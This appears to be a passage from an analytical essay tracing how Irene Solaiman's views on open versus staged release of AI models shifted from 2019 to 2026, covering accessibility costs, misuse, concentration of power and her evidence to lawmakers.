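The second criticism is more fundamental because it concerns one of the main reasons for openness. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that open AI can let people inspect, reuse and build on a system, but deny that openness alone reduces the concentration of power. Large technology companies co-opted many traditional open-source projects, and Widder and colleagues argue that talk of openness often helps these companies strengthen their position in AI as well.

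This objection applies more strongly to the gradient as a diagram than to the rest of the paper. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that ordinary computers were unlikely to run large models and that public money should help close the gap. But a model's level on the gradient didn't depend on what it cost to run, so two models could both count as downloadable even if one ran on a laptop and the other needed a data centre.

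### From availability to access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap by separating availability from accessibility. A component is available if the developer has released it, and accessible if people can use it in practice. The paper divides accessibility into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Technical usability covers the skill a person needs, which depends on factors such as interfaces and software tools. Utility is whether the system suits the user's purpose, for example whether it works in their language.

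Their most detailed example of resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights and 405 billion parameters. At full precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights fill 810 gigabytes. An H100, the Nvidia processor in the example, holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11. The model can handle about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and using all of that takes another 123 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 933 gigabytes, which requires 12 processors. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 each, the processors cost $300,000, not including the servers to hold them.

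Electricity would add about $13,000 a year at average American prices. An owner who stored each parameter in one byte would need only eight processors, which would cost $200,000. Renting eight through Hugging Face and running them continuously would cost about $578,000 a year.

Solaiman and colleagues compared this with GPT-4, a closed model. OpenAI supplied the hardware, and people could use its chatbot just by typing into a text box. Llama was more available, but for most people it was less accessible if they had to run it themselves.

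Few people had to run Llama themselves, because other companies ran it and sold access for about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. GPT-4 cost $10 and $30. Customers who used Llama this way gave up the privacy and control of running it at home, but they could switch to another company offering the same model, whereas only OpenAI and its partners could offer GPT-4.

Accessibility also affects misuse. On the 2023 gradient, risk becomes harder to control as a system becomes more open. But an easy interface can let people who could never set up an open model use a closed one, and some of them mean harm. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps that add a simple interface to an image model, which people have used to make fake sexual images, including of minors. The hardware for the largest open models costs $300,000, which keeps most amateurs from running them, but nobody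 can monitor for misuse when people run a model on their own computers.

The other parts of accessibility also bring both benefits and risks. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, supported dozens. Supporting more languages lets more people use a model comfortably, but it also helps attackers in places where companies spend less on monitoring. The paper lists benefits and risks like these for each factor but gives no method for weighing them, leaving that to developers and policymakers.

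The paper only partly answers Widder and colleagues. It explains why releasing weights may not make a model accessible to everyone, and cites their work. But the $300,000 only pays for running a finished model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that only a handful of large companies and governments can afford to train such systems, so cheaper access would add users but few builders. Much of the money for hardware also goes to one company, Nvidia, which is now buying Hugging Face.

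Costs have moved in both directions since the paper appeared. Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s, worth $875,000 at the same prices. For those who can afford the hardware, Moonshot made the model easier to use by also publishing some of its own software for running it efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Small models had already become much more capable. Solaiman and colleagues mention a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that runs on a phone and performs about as well on standard tests as GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The price of hardware may keep amateurs away from the largest open models for a while, but they can still use small ones like Microsoft's.

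## Whether her position moved toward openness, and why

In 2019 Solaiman was explaining why OpenAI had kept a model from the public for nine months. By 2025 she was working out what it costs to run an open one. That looks like a move toward openness, but "changing position" can mean four things, and not all of them involve a change of mind. Someone can ask a different question, weigh the same concerns differently, believe different facts, or recommend something different. Her three main texts compare like this:

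| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How should OpenAI release GPT-2? | What options does any developer have? | Who can use a component after its release? |
| Main concern | Misuse | Concentration of power, weighed against risk | Benefits and harms of wider use |
| Belief about the facts | Misuse by amateurs is less imminent than OpenAI thought | Large companies are closing their systems | Fears of AI disinformation are overstated |
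| Recommendation | Full release of GPT-2, after staging | No single level, but safeguards at all of them | Consider access as well as release |

### Misuse and concentration of power

The most obvious change is in the question being asked, and that alone could explain some of the other differences. A company that withheld a model because of misuse concerns will write mainly about misuse when it explains the decision. Someone comparing Google, OpenAI and volunteer groups will notice which of them share their work.

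The way she weighs the concerns seems to have changed too. In the 2023 paper, Solaiman discusses six considerations for a release, starting with concentration of power, then social harms such as bias, then malicious use. She doesn't call this order a ranking, and when she introduces concentration of power as one of the most prominent arguments for access, she could be describing what other people think. But she also criticises large companies in her own voice. She writes that they can punish dissent, and that the people their systems affect most "must be empowered to shape systems that also benefit them", or to opt out.

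The 2019 report contains no comparable criticism of large companies. The nearest thing is a short passage on fairness, in which Solaiman and colleagues worried that the cost of computing would shut people out of AI research. They wanted to keep private sharing of models from doing too much harm to researchers with little computing power, and they warned about commercial conflicts of interest. They also noted that a model built mainly on English favours English speakers. In 2023 this concern about language broadened into a worry about Western companies imposing their values on users elsewhere.

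*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) based the case for release on GPT-2's benefits as well as on the lack of detected misuse, such as spam. Solaiman and her co-authors listed uses that people had already found for GPT-2, including completing code, correcting grammar, writing poetry and running chatbots, and said this variety made them more confident about releasing the larger models.

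Solaiman still took misuse seriously in 2023. She wrote that the potential for harm grows as the quality of generated text and images improves, and cited research that found GPT-3 significantly riskier than GPT-2 as a source of extremist writing. She had also added a concern about power, which she discussed at greater length than misuse.

### Disinformation and a correction

Her beliefs about disinformation changed more clearly. In 2025 Solaiman and colleagues wrote that AI-generated disinformation matters only as much as its distribution, and that studies show the concerns about it are overstated. They cite one work for this, and add that the concerns may change over time and with events such as elections. They also argue that the perception of widespread disinformation can itself do harm, citing a survey of 100,000 people in 47 countries in which 59% worried about false news.

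Fake news was one of OpenAI's main reasons for withholding GPT-2, so this is a real change in one of the beliefs behind the staged release. The 2025 claim doesn't contradict the Cornell experiments, because Kreps and McCain measured whether readers believed an article they were shown, while the claim is mostly about how many people see it.

It is also unclear how many of the seven authors share the belief because, according to a footnote, being an author doesn't mean endorsing every part of the paper. Solaiman is the first author and takes responsibility for any errors, so it is fairer to attribute the claim to her than to the others.

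Meanwhile, she had become more worried about easy-to-use interfaces. In her May 2025 talk, Solaiman mentioned the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas that January, after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. She blamed the system's ease of use, not the model. OpenAI had kept that model's weights private, so the example counts against the assumption that closed models are safe, though it doesn't show that open models are any safer.

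She made her one explicit correction of her earlier work in the same talk. She showed her 2023 diagram of the gradient and pointed to the words "broader integration" at the bottom, which she said she "didn't think through". Since then she had seen open-weight models, particularly DeepSeek's smaller ones, built into more products and services. Besides the race to build the most powerful model, she now also saw a race to supply this wider ecosystem.

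The 2025 paper gives a reason this might happen. A provider can change a hosted model without notice, which may break software that depends on it. A company that downloads the weights can keep the same version for as long as it likes. If the model is also cheap to run, the company has good reason to build on it and stay with it. Solaiman and her co-authors leave open when users will prefer open-weight models, but they think the answer will affect countries' influence.

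Later figures suggest that she was right to correct herself. Solaiman and three colleagues reported more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba (Hugging Face, 2026). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year.

The same report gives mixed evidence on whether openness spreads power. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those on the site, received 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are a rough measure because automated systems inflate them, but a few suppliers can evidently dominate open models too. However, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of them adapt or compress models that large organisations have trained, so they have gained influence over how people use models but still can't build the largest ones.

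Her correction concerns only how widely people would adopt open models. She did not say she had been wrong about misuse or GPT-2. The correction can support arguments both for and against openness. If thousands of products depend on one downloaded model, more people benefit from it, but a flaw in it also reaches more people, and its developer can't correct every copy.

### What she has asked developers and lawmakers to do

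Her advice to developers has changed less than her reasons for it. She supported full release for GPT-2 after nine months of study, and in 2023 she declined to name a best level on the gradient. In 2025 she and her co-authors still thought that publishing weights in stages, on a set schedule, could help people understand threats and trust the process. They also noted that Alibaba gave its larger Qwen2 models more restrictive licences than its smaller ones, which were licensed permissively. OpenAI had also been more careful with its larger models in 2019.

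Solaiman said much more about the law after 2019. The GPT-2 report addressed its recommendations to people working in AI. In the 2023 paper, she wrote that policymakers must require safety measures where feasible, and she suggested that regulators could make documentation and audits compulsory for high-risk releases.

She did not want those rules to single out open models. In May 2023 she discussed the gradient with Justin Hendrix in the podcast episode *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*. Hendrix suggested it was too early for lawmakers to restrict open release, and she replied that a crackdown on open-source models "feels really counterproductive to the research world". Her example was watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so that software can recognise that output later. Researchers at the University of Maryland had been able to test a watermark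 on OPT because Meta had made the model accessible.

Hendrix also asked about proposals to make developers obtain a licence before releasing a model. Solaiman feared an "undue regulatory burden on smaller actors", who don't have billions of dollars for testing. She also couldn't see where a regulator would set the threshold, since researchers often judged a model's capability by arbitrary tests that left out its social effects.

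#### GPT-4chan

Her main example of this problem was GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher made it by fine-tuning an open model on posts from the "politically incorrect" section of 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to Solaiman, it wasn't particularly powerful and "just spewed really gross outputs". A licensing rule based on capability would have missed it, but Hugging Face took it down because of its content.

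This is a good argument against using capability as the only test, but a weaker one against licensing in general, because a regulator could license the most capable models and deal with toxic ones separately. It also shows where Solaiman disagrees with people who want everything open. She defended the removal and told Hendrix, "I don't consider myself an open source fundamentalist." She described GPT-4chan to policymakers but otherwise tried not to publicise it, because she didn't want more people playing with it.

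#### Her evidence to the House of Lords

That November, Solaiman gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. Lord Hall asked whether some models should have to pass safety tests before release (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She replied, "Yes, absolutely," though she may only have been accepting his invitation to answer first. She then said plainly that risk assessments before deployment are necessary, but didn't say whether the law should require them. She added that some risks, such as the effects on jobs, show up only after people have been using a model for a while.

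The committee's chair asked how anyone can test an open model before release if other people are going to fine-tune it afterwards. Solaiman answered that developers publish a model card, a summary of a model's uses and test results, and that Hugging Face can take weights off its site. Neither measure tests the altered version, so her answer left the problem unsolved. It was already a known problem, because the Middlebury researchers had shown in 2019 how readily GPT-2 adapted to extremist material.

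She was already separating openness from access in 2023, and the 2025 paper developed that distinction as its main idea. She told the committee that a large open model may be inaccessible to researchers who don't have the computers to run it.

### Her views and Hugging Face's lobbying

Solaiman does not say in any of these statements that she has come to favour openness more. Her March 2023 newsletter and the 2026 report don't say so either. In May 2023 she wrote an essay about the gradient for Wired. She told Hendrix that one of its examples was video, where there was less research and people wanted more control over risk. Meta, otherwise keen on openness, had held back its video generator.

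Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists nine authors, with Solaiman first in order of contribution. They argue that open development "decentralizes power" but gives developers less control over risk, and they reject an "all-or-nothing" view of release. If users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face may make it less visible, ask its owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. These options resemble a small version of the gradient, applied to models already on the site.

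Other documents give only the company's position. In unsigned written evidence to the same Lords inquiry, Hugging Face argued that a fully open model helps research but risks misuse, and that people can still use a hosted model to write disinformation. It asked for rules proportionate to how people use a system. Solaiman made similar points in oral evidence two months later, and added that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry, noting that she worked in industry herself.

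Hugging Face lists about three dozen policy documents from 2022 to March 2026, most addressed to American or European authorities. Only one, her evidence to the Lords, appears under her name. She told Hendrix that she had built the company's policy work, so she probably influenced many of the others, but readers cannot tell which arguments are hers.

The strongest statement for openness came in a July 2026 industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Hugging Face and 24 other organisations signed. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but they oppose "premature restrictions on open models" and suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

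Zellers and colleagues had made much the same case about fake news in 2019. Solaiman and her co-authors replied that release also enables misuse, and she has not withdrawn that reply in her own writing. She did not sign the 2026 letter, and treating it as her opinion would make her seem to have moved much further than her signed work suggests.

The March 2026 report is harder to dismiss because she is a named author. She and her colleagues call open source "a foundational layer for building, evaluating, and governing AI systems" and write that relying only on closed systems often costs more. They don't discuss misuse. The report is more favourable to openness than her other signed texts, but it is about activity on Hugging Face's site and doesn't advise developers on whether to release a dangerous model.

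### Possible causes

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, which helps to explain why it published the full model in November 2019. The finding explains little of what Solaiman wrote later, and it does not seem to have reassured her about language models in general. By 2023 she was warning that misuse would grow and that people could not wait for long-term evidence about powerful systems. The finding may help to explain her greater calm about disinformation in 2025, but she and her co-authors cited other research there.

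Leaks don't seem to have persuaded Solaiman that limits on access are pointless. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023 and whose weights soon appeared on 4chan. Solaiman had posted the gradient paper that February, before the leak, so the leak can't explain what she wrote there. She brought it up herself in the May interview with Hendrix, and called it "a bummer" that developers couldn't try out new ways of releasing models without having to trust the researchers they shared them with. She wanted gated access to work, and after Stable Diffusion's leak she had also asked for better protection of the weights.

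The closing of large companies' models is a better explanation. If this influenced her, we would expect her to worry more about concentration of power after 2019 without worrying less about misuse, and that is what happened. Her survey showed large companies moving toward the closed end of the gradient, and she told Hendrix that GPT-2 marked the point when systems "really started to close". She did not say that the staged release caused this, or that she regretted the release.

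Observers outside Hugging Face noticed the trend too. Chatham House, a British policy institute, wrote that OpenAI had moved further from openness with GPT-3 and GPT-4 and that Google wasn't sharing its innovations either. It also claimed that OpenAI didn't provide even basic documentation for either model. That claim is overstated for GPT-3, since Solaiman's 2023 paper cites its model card.

Her move to Hugging Face in 2022 also fits the timing. Her later work is more favorable to openness and pays more attention to what helps open models spread, as we would expect if the job changed her views. Hugging Face funded the 2023 research, and in the 2025 talk she linked her new interest in the open ecosystem to her job with the words "sitting from my role". Her daily work gave her a close view of how people adopt open models, so the job could have changed her beliefs by giving her better information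 as well as an interest to defend.

Her defence of removing GPT-4chan doesn't show that she is independent of her employer, because her employer decided to remove it. Her evidence to the Lords is a better test. When Lord Hall asked whether compulsory testing might harm open models, she could easily have defended her company's business, but she talked instead about how little the existing tests for bias reveal. Another witness, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, warned that only a few companies might be able to afford the tests. She may well have agreed, since she had made a similar point about licensing in May, but a lobbyist would probably have repeated it.

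People also choose employers whose aims they already share, so Solaiman may have joined Hugging Face because she favoured wider access. In that case, the job would be more a result of her views than a cause of them.

Part of the apparent change may come from who was writing. If the 2019 report gave her own interests less room, they should appear there briefly and get more space once she wrote alone, as bias and researchers' access to computing both do. Her criticism of powerful companies barely appears in 2019, but a report published in OpenAI's name was an unlikely place for it, so we can infer little from this about what she thought at the time. She may have moved less than a comparison of the texts suggests. The difference in authorship can't explain the 2025 claim about disinformation or her correction about integration, which are new beliefs about events after 2019.

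The two most plausible causes of her greater concern about power are large companies closing their models and her new job. They are hard to separate because both came before the 2023 paper. The best evidence would be her views on release in 2020 or 2021, when OpenAI was offering GPT-3 only through an API and she had not yet joined Hugging Face. If she was already worried about concentration of power then, the job can't have been the original cause.
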